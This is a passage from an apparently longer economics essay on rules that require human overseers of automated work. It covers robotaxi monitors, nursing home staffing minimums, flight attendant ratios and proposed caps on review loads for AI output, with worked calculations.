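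It is also unclear how much radiologists' jobs depend on the law. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that "a great deal of radiologists" could already be replaced with AI. According to AuntMinnie, health system leaders see regulation as the obstacle, though the article argues that AI isn't ready to take over. If the leaders are right, hospitals already employ more radiologists than they would without the signature rule. But the rule protects most of these jobs only as long as a radiologist spends minutes on each scan.

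### When cheaper output needs more overseers

The number of overseers can also rise with automation. If AI makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it, and if every item still needs a proper review, firms need more reviewers.

Suppose an item costs $10 to produce and $5 to review, each review takes six minutes, and an industry employs 100 reviewers. AI then cuts the production cost to $1. The table assumes that the price equals the total cost and shows how many reviewers the industry would need at two elasticities of demand. At an elasticity of 1, customers spend the same total whatever the price. An elasticity of 0.2 is close to a common estimate for medical care, where insurers pay most of the bill and patients respond little to prices.

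| Review after AI arrives | Cost per item | Reviewers, elasticity 1 | Reviewers, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes, as before | $6.00 | 250 | 120 |
| Three minutes | $3.50 | 214 | 67 |
| 3.6 seconds | $1.05 | 14 | 2 |

As long as the review takes six minutes, any increase in sales creates jobs for reviewers. If AI also halves the review time, whether reviewer jobs increase or decrease depends on how strongly customers respond to the lower price. If AI cuts the review to 3.6 seconds, sales would have to grow a hundredfold to keep all 100 reviewers employed. At an elasticity of 1, they grow only about fourteenfold.

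A headcount rule permits all three outcomes, so the optimistic case depends on something else, such as liability, inspection or the difficulty of the task, to keep reviews long. At Cigna, cheaper denials led to many more denials, but the doctors handled the extra volume by signing in batches.

If AI makes it easier to start an insurer or a clinic, new firms could also add mandated jobs, because each has to hire its own overseers. In the example of the merging firms, 800 new firms would restore the original 2,000 jobs. Returning volume per overseer to its starting level would take 10,000 firms in total, which is much harder to imagine. The required overseers also cost each new firm $200,000 a year, starting before it has sold anything, and AI does not reduce that cost.

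### A person in every robotaxi

A staffing rule protects jobs more reliably if it requires a person for each unit that can't take on much more work. If a law sets the crew per train, a railway can add cars without adding crew. A taxi usually carries one group of passengers at a time, so if the law requires a person in every robotaxi, more rides soon require more people.

Minneapolis considered such a rule in 2026, when four city council members proposed that every driverless taxi carry a licensed driver as a "safety monitor", with immediate access to the steering, brakes and accelerator. Companies would have to pay monitors at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles that Minneapolis is considering requiring*). The sponsors wanted to ensure safety and protect the jobs of the city's Uber and Lyft drivers, according to MPR News' *As Waymo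 test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions* (2026). One sponsor, Jamal Osman, argued that drivers spend their earnings locally, whereas money spent on Waymo rides goes "back to Silicon Valley". Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, judged that protecting jobs was the bigger aim.

The rule would have required far more labour than Waymo's usual arrangement. A fleet of 1,000 cars with a monitor in each needs 1,000 people on duty when all the cars are out. The same fleet needs about 23 remote assistants at the ratio Waymo reported in February, which was 43 vehicles per assistant. If each car ran 16 hours a day, seven days a week, the fleet would need 2,800 full-time monitors. A company could raise the number of rides per monitor by cutting empty miles or by using larger, shared vehicles, but each monitor would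 still cover far fewer rides than a remote assistant.

Those 2,800 jobs would exist only if a company chose to run the cars. At an assumed wage of $17 an hour and two rides an hour, a monitor adds $8.50 to the cost of each ride, on top of what the company pays for the technology meant to replace a driver. Waymo called the proposal a "de facto ban". If Waymo had stayed away, the ordinance would have created no monitor jobs, but it would still have protected Uber and Lyft drivers by keeping a competitor out. The employment floor counts only the jobs a rule creates at the units it covers, so it leaves out this protection for existing drivers.

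The council passed the ordinance on 1 October, and Mayor Jacob Frey explained his veto in a television interview the next day (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Frey also regarded the ordinance as a back-door ban and wanted the state to regulate instead. On 15 October seven council members voted to override the veto, two short of the nine needed (MPR News, 2026, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*). The sponsors said they would try again. The ordinance would have taken effect in October 2027. Waymo was still testing in the city with people behind the wheel and no paying passengers.

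Boston councillors had made a similar proposal a year earlier. It would also have kept robotaxis off the streets until the city had studied their effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

Several state legislatures have tried to require a person in heavy driverless trucks, which the legal weight limit also keeps from getting bigger. California's governor vetoed one such bill in 2023. Union leader Lorena Gonzalez Fletcher estimated that removing the drivers would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state (Fortune, 2023). The governor vetoed another in 2024, according to the state's air quality regulator (CARB, 2024). In 2025 Colorado's governor vetoed a bill that had passed 55 to 9 in one chamber and 27 to 8 in the other (votes from Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning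 driverless trucks*).

Four vetoes are a small sample, but they suggest that rules requiring many workers are politically difficult to enact. One compliance officer costs a large bank almost nothing, so the bank has little reason to fight the requirement. A rule requiring a person in every vehicle is effective at preserving jobs because companies must pay a wage for each vehicle, but that expense also gives them a strong reason to oppose it.

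Massachusetts drivers got protection without any staffing rule. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, reported that the governor's office dropped a provision to legalise driverless ride-hailing after unions objected, including one representing over 70,000 drivers. Keeping robotaxis illegal avoids rising volume per overseer, but it gives up whatever safety and convenience the cars offer.

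### What the remaining overseers earn

A firm that can't legally operate without a particular person has a good reason to pay that person well. In the merger example, each of the 200 remaining firms has $250 million in revenue and, if its profits allowed, would pay its two overseers $2.5 million each rather than close.

A merged firm won't have to pay overseers more if many people hold the licence. The mergers eliminated 1,600 of the 2,000 posts, leaving 400 posts and five licensed overseers for each. Overseers without a post will accept any salary better than their next-best job offers, so the firm needs to pay little more than that. If only 300 people held the licence, firms would have to outbid one another for them, and pay could rise until some firms gave up. Mergers therefore increase what a firm could afford to pay but reduce what it has to pay, at least until the surplus overseers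 retire or change careers.

The proposed robotaxi monitors would have had little bargaining power. They needed only a driver's licence, which most adults have, so their pay would probably have stayed close to the legal minimum. Radiologists can bargain for more because training takes many years and hospitals are short of them. Doctorow's scenario would turn that shortage into a surplus, with about 29,000 qualified people competing for 3,200 posts.

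Ewell argues that even without mass dismissals, payment per scan will fall as AI lets radiologists read more scans, and the lower pay will drive people out of the profession. Fees won't necessarily fall, because in the United States public insurers set many of them and may be slow to cut them. Faster reading would also make up for part of any cut. A radiologist who reads 80% more scans, about the gain in the Swedish mammography trial, could accept a 44% lower fee per scan and earn the same. If people did leave, the shortage of radiologists would eventually return and support the pay of those who stayed.

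Some economists expect people who take responsibility for AI's work to earn more. Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, call this a "compliance premium", meaning that wages hold up better in jobs that absorb risk. They divided 923 occupations into 2,087 work activities and had four AI models score each activity for how well AI could do it and how much harm a failure could cause. When 31 human experts checked 100 of the activities, they tended to see more risk than the models did in those where the models disagreed. Gao and Huang interpret this as the caution of people who would be liable for a mistake.

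The premium is a hypothesis that the study doesn't test, because its scores measure how easily AI could replace an activity and it doesn't estimate effects on wages. The scoring formula also partly determines the result. It caps the automation index at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 where a failure could lead to serious litigation, and sets it to zero where a failure could injure or kill someone. High-risk work therefore looks resistant to automation whatever AI can do. In practice, the software could do the risky work while one person signs for a very large amount of it.

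The hypothesis also holds only if overseers are scarce or able to refuse the job. Philip Jackson, the debt collection lawyer, was paid 2.4 cents per debtor to take on personal liability. Higher pay is more plausible for people who can find errors that others miss. In the model by Catalini, Hui and Wu, such people should become more valuable as automation gets cheaper. But a firm has no reason to pay them extra if the rule accepts any licensed person's signature.

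## Whether rules that tie staff to volume hold better

If volume per overseer rose just as fast under ratio rules, the wording of headcount rules could not be the cause. American nursing homes allow a comparison within one industry, because a federal headcount rule and state ratio rules cover the same work. Nurses mostly provide care rather than check decisions, so the comparison is better evidence about staffing levels than about how many errors overseers catch.

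### Two kinds of rule in nursing homes

The federal rule requires a registered nurse on duty for at least eight consecutive hours a day, seven days a week, regardless of the number of residents. It also requires enough staff to meet residents' needs, but sets no number.

KFF's *A Look at Nursing Facility Characteristics in 2025* reports that 14,742 nursing homes housed about 1.24 million people in July 2025, an average of 84 per home. Eight hours of a registered nurse's time comes to 5.7 minutes per resident in a home of average size and 2.4 minutes in a home with 200 residents.

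Most homes employ far more nurses than this. AARP's *Nursing Home Quality and Safety Dashboard* reports that residents received an average of 3.9 hours of nursing a day in the third quarter of 2026, including 0.7 hours from registered nurses. That is about 59 registered-nurse hours a day in an average home, or seven times the federal minimum. The rule therefore leaves most homes free to cut back. KFF found that registered-nurse time per resident fell by 21% between 2015 and 2024. Each hour of a registered nurse's time therefore had to cover about 27% more residents, even though the average number of residents per home fell by about 5%. The pandemic and a shortage of nurses probably explain much of the decline in nursing time, but the federal rule would have allowed a much larger one.

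Many states also require a minimum number of nursing hours per resident per day, which works as a ratio rule. The Economic Policy Institute counted 29 states with a minimum below 3.5 hours, six with a minimum of 3.5 or more, and 15 with none.

### What the state minimums changed

The largest recent study followed nearly 6,900 nursing homes in 22 states from 2010 to 2023. Eleven of the states had no staffing minimum during that period and served as a comparison group. Penn LDI, the health economics institute where several of the researchers work, reports that minimums raised staffing without causing closures. Annual labour costs rose by about $273,000 per home and patient revenue by about $546,000. The lead author, Rachel Werner, called the revenue increase "a bit of a mystery".

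Most of the extra staff were practical nurses, who typically train for about a year, and nurse aides. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, points out in *Health Affairs Staffing Mandates Improve Staffing Minimal Impact on Finances and Closures* that the study did not check whether homes had cut cleaning, catering or activities to pay for the added workers.

An earlier study, Chen and Grabowski's *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes* (2015), found similar cuts when it tracked individual homes through rule changes in California and Ohio. Total nursing hours per resident rose by 5%, but the share of professional nurses fell, and homes employed fewer staff outside direct care. The rules counted every hour of direct care equally and did not count other staff's hours.

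California raised its minimum again in 2018, from 3.2 to 3.5 hours per resident per day, and added a minimum of 2.4 hours for aides. Bowblis and Brunt (2024), in *Do Minimum Staffing Levels Improve Nursing Home Quality?*, compared California's homes with those in neighbouring states that had not changed their rules. Total hours rose by 4.8% more in California, or 0.184 hours per resident per day. In a home with 84 residents, that is roughly two more eight-hour shifts a day.

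*Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare* (Matsudaira, 2014) compared nursing homes within California. The homes furthest below an earlier staffing minimum hired the most, as expected if the minimum caused the hiring. Aide hours rose by 10% on average and by up to 30% in some homes.

All these studies found that volume per worker fell after a state introduced or raised a minimum. This is good evidence that how a staffing rule is worded matters, although the effects are modest and the gain in quality is uncertain. Matsudaira found no effect on patients, and Bowblis and Brunt found improvement, some of it weak, in only three of 13 measures. Chen and Grabowski found fewer serious violations and better results for some conditions. The economist Patricia Tong estimated that 0.29 more nursing hours per resident reduced deaths in California by 4.6%, according to *The Trump Administration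 is Jeopardizing The Lives of Thousands of Elderly Americans*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

The shift to cheaper staff may explain part of the disagreement. *Do Minimum Quality Standards Improve Quality?*, which used national data from 1996 to 2005, found that raising the minimum for licensed nurses by half an hour improved quality by 25%. Minimums for direct-care staff had no significant effect, possibly because homes met them with less skilled workers. A ratio rule for AI oversight could also be met with less skilled reviewers if it didn't specify their qualifications.

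### Minimums without penalties

Since 2022, New York has required nursing homes to provide 3.5 hours of care per resident per day, with fines of up to $2,000 a day. In the first 18 months, over 400 homes broke the rule and the state penalised none of them, according to *Nursing homes violate staffing law, but don’t get penalized* (2024). PBJ320's *NY nursing homes fell short of staffing standards* found that in 2025 homes still reported staffing below the minimum on 57.1% of the days in their payroll records, and on 78.4% of weekend days.

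The fine would be large enough to make understaffing unprofitable if New York collected it regularly. Suppose a home with 84 residents falls short by 0.3 staff hours per resident each day. It saves about 25 hours of work a day, or $756 at $30 an hour. A $2,000 fine outweighs that saving if the home expects to pay it for at least 38% of the days it is short-staffed.

Massachusetts reduced its penalties for dozens of nursing homes after a trade group asked it to, and it does not enforce its staffing minimum for registered nurses, according to the Plymouth Independent's *Half of all nursing homes in Massachusetts are understaffed*.

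Nursing homes also break the federal headcount rule. According to the Economic Policy Institute, over half did so on at least one day in 2018, and 7% on at least 30 days. That year the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) announced that any home with seven or more days in a quarter without a registered nurse would lose a star from its public staffing rating. *Assessing the impact of enforcement and compliance with minimum staffing standards* (2022) found that this penalty raised both compliance and staffing, and that having a registered nurse present every day improved several measures of quality.

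An enforced headcount rule can therefore do more good than a ratio that a state ignores. But a growing home could comply fully with the federal rule and still spread the same eight hours over more residents.

### The federal hours rule

In May 2024 CMS tried to add a national ratio. The rule required 3.48 nursing hours per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides, and a registered nurse on site around the clock. The reasons given in *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2024) include the wide differences between state rules and evidence that staffing affects safety.

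At the 2025 numbers of homes and residents, the 0.55-hour minimum would have required the equivalent of about 119,000 full-time registered nurses, compared with about 21,000 under the eight-hour rule. Homes employ the equivalent of about 152,000, so the industry as a whole could cut 86% of its registered-nurse hours under the eight-hour rule, but only about a fifth under the 0.55-hour minimum.

Werner (2026), in *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*, calculated that 83% of nursing homes fell below the new minimums for at least half of 2023 and that meeting them would add 46,868 jobs. The industry put the yearly cost at up to $6.8 billion, about twice the government's estimate.

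The rule never took effect. Two federal district courts struck down its main provisions in 2025, and that July Congress barred CMS from enforcing them through September 2034. In December the agency withdrew them and restored the eight-hour rule, effective February 2026. In *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), CMS called the minimums "one-size-fits-all" and warned that rural and tribal homes that could not find nurses might close. Eighteen state attorneys general have since asked for new minimums for certain for-profit homes, according to OPEN MINDS's *18 States Urge CMS To Reinstate Targeted Nursing Home Staffing Mandate*.

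The risk of closure matters because residents can't benefit from a staffing standard if their home shuts. The study of 22 states found no such effect, but most state minimums were lower than the federal one would have been. Like the vetoed robotaxi rules, the federal rule required many workers and met strong opposition.

### Removing seats to save an attendant

Cabin crew rules show how firms respond when required staffing rises in steps. An American airliner with 150 seats needs three flight attendants, and one with 151 needs four. In 2007 JetBlue removed a row of seats from its Airbus A320s, cutting each plane from 156 seats to 150 so that it needed three attendants instead of four. The British airline easyJet made the same change to some of its Airbus A319s in 2022, when it was short of crew. Ryanair's newest Boeing 737s have 197 seats, just below the point at which European rules would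 require a fifth attendant.

JetBlue's change raised the number of seats per attendant from 39 to 50, the most the rule allows. An airline that flies twice as many of these aircraft still needs twice as many attendants. Firms that stay just below a threshold therefore use up the slack in a ratio, but they must still add staff as volume grows.

Crossing the 150-seat threshold is sometimes profitable. Suppose a fourth attendant costs $240 a flight. On a plane with 156 seats, the airline must earn an extra $40 from each of the six seats above the threshold to cover that cost, but with 162 seats it needs only $20 from each of twelve. JetBlue later refitted its A320s with 162 seats and so needed the fourth attendant again.

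Some nursing rules also raise staffing requirements in steps. Maryland's regulations, published by the Division of State Documents, require one full-time supervising registered nurse for up to 99 residents, two for 100 to 199 and three for 200 to 299. A home with 99 residents that admits one more has to employ a second supervisor, so it may leave the bed empty. A rule that sets staff hours per resident avoids such large steps.

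### China's limit on vehicles per remote operator

China's transport ministry set a staffing ratio for driverless taxis in trial guidelines issued in December 2023. With a city government's consent, a company may replace the person in the car with remote safety staff in designated areas, but it needs at least one remote staff member for every three vehicles. A fleet of 1,000 taxis would need 334 people on duty, compared with about 23 at the ratio Waymo reported.

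Companies soon wanted more vehicles per person. In 2025 Pony.ai, a Chinese robotaxi operator, said it was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 vehicles by the end of the year, ten times the ministry's limit of three. These assistants may have different duties from the staff the limit covers, or local authorities may accept a looser ratio. Companies can easily avoid the limit if only the job title differs, but the limit wastes labour if the cars now need much less help.

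### Two proposals for AI review

Two proposals from 2026 would limit the work that reaches each reviewer of AI output. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a guide prepared for the Australian government, advises organisations that run AI agents to set a maximum review load per person for each level of risk. If the load exceeds that maximum, the system must slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

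Suppose ten reviewers can each check 80 actions a day, and the agents start producing 1,000 a day. The organisation can hire three more reviewers or pause enough agents to bring the number back to 800. Delaying approvals won't help for long, because the queue grows by 200 actions a day. After 20 working days, the backlog is 4,000 actions, or a week's work for the whole team.

The guide also recommends testing reviewers at their normal pace with planted cases, as an inspector could. When the planted cases are past cases, people first establish the right answers with plenty of time. The results could help an organisation set the maximum, but the guide is voluntary, and a firm that sets its own maximum can also raise it.

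For institutions open to outside submissions, Naito proposes to limit what enters review. Each verified person may submit only a certain number of items, and the institution caps the hours its reviewers work on them. Submitters could respond by making each item longer, so Naito adds a complexity score based on countable features, such as pages and patent claims. If xᵢ is the count of one feature divided by its usual level, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature, the score is

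S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

With all weights equal to 1, an application with twice the usual number of pages, claims and references scores 8. An ordinary one scores 1 and goes straight into the queue. Anyone who exceeds the limit on items or complexity has to spend personal time on each extra submission, for example by waiting at an office that checks identities. Naito uses waiting only to show that such a system is possible and hopes for something less burdensome.

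Naito estimated the benefit by running 100,000 simulations with different assumed growth rates. The table compares several designs with a policy of only adding reviewers. The gain is the extra time before the load exceeds capacity.

| Design | Simulations in which it outlasts adding reviewers | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on submissions and complexity score | 91% | 3 years |
| Complexity score only | 76% | 1 year |
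| Limit on submissions only | 16% | −1 year |
| Both, with a weak score that stops working after five years | 20% | 0 |
| Both, if items do not take longer to review over time | 94.5% | At least 16 years |

The limit does badly on its own partly because Naito assumes that running it diverts money from hiring reviewers. If the full design diverted no money, the median gain would be five years. The full design's advantage depends mainly on the score continuing to work. If submitters learn to defeat the score within about six years, the full design outlasts adding reviewers in fewer than half of the simulations, however strong the score was at first.

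These results depend on assumed ranges, and nobody has tried the full design. Even under that design, half of demand exceeds capacity by year ten in the median simulation, so many submitters would have to wait or give up. The proposal protects the quality of review but, unlike a ratio, does not create more jobs for reviewers as demand grows.

### Objections to tying staff to volume

Governments loosen ratios when they become expensive. Canada used to require one flight attendant for every 40 passengers. In 2015 it let airlines choose one for every 50 seats instead, which reduced the required crew on a full 150-seat aircraft from four to three. In 2022 Florida lowered its minimum for nurse aides from 2.5 hours per resident to two. *Reducing minimum direct care staffing requirements in Florida nursing homes* (Peterson and Jester, 2025) reports that total care fell from 3.93 hours per resident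 in April 2021 to 3.60 in October 2022. The study had no comparison group, and staffing per resident was unusually high across the country in 2021, so the new law probably explains only part of the fall.

But loosening a ratio requires a public decision that opponents can contest, whereas U.S. Bank could let its investigators' workload grow without outside approval. Governments also tighten ratios, as California did. ASPE's *State Experiences with Minimum Nursing Staff Ratios for Nursing Facilities*, a federal study of eight states, found that recent changes typically followed publicity about poor care, and that a ratio's durability often depended on which authority had set it. Writing a ratio into statute may keep an agency from changing it, but the legislature still can. Courts can also strike down a statutory limit, as the Supreme Court did with Arizona's limit on train length.

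A ratio also needs a definition of volume, and firms will adapt to whichever one the law uses. After the European Patent Office introduced higher fees for applications with many claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection, according to studies that Naito cites. An AI company could bundle fifty decisions into one "case" in the same way. The best response is to count something the firm can't easily combine, such as each patient refused treatment, and to measure reviewers' hours as well. Where no good count exists, a cap on reviewers' hours still prevents overload. Such limits can face legal resistance. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting applicants to 25 claims as of right, but withdrew it two years later after a court challenge.

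Counting all cases equally is a more serious problem, because software tends to take over the easy ones first. Suppose an easy case takes one minute and a hard one 15. If 10% are hard, 80 cases take a reviewer 192 minutes. If half are hard, they take 640 minutes, more than an eight-hour day, although the reviewer still meets a daily limit of 80.

Regulators can weight items by difficulty. Bowblis (2022), in *The Need for an Economically Feasible Nursing Home Staffing Regulation*, tested a benchmark that adjusts staffing to residents' needs. Illinois uses staffing adjusted in this way to set a bonus for nursing homes of up to $38.68 a day for each resident on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. HealthDay's *Policy Incentivizing High Staffing of Nursing Homes May Improve Patient Health* (2026) reports modest improvements in health. But weighting gives firms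 a reason to misclassify cases, so inspectors have to check the categories as well as the count.

Finally, a fixed ratio wastes labour when machines become more reliable, as a two-radiologist rule would have done in the Swedish mammography trial. The ratio should therefore change when tests justify it. In the earlier model of review time, halving the machine's error rate from 1% to 0.5% cut the best review time from 138 seconds to 97, with no more errors missed. A regulator could then raise the limit on items per overseer by about 40%, once the firm had shown on a random sample of its own cases that the error rate had halved.
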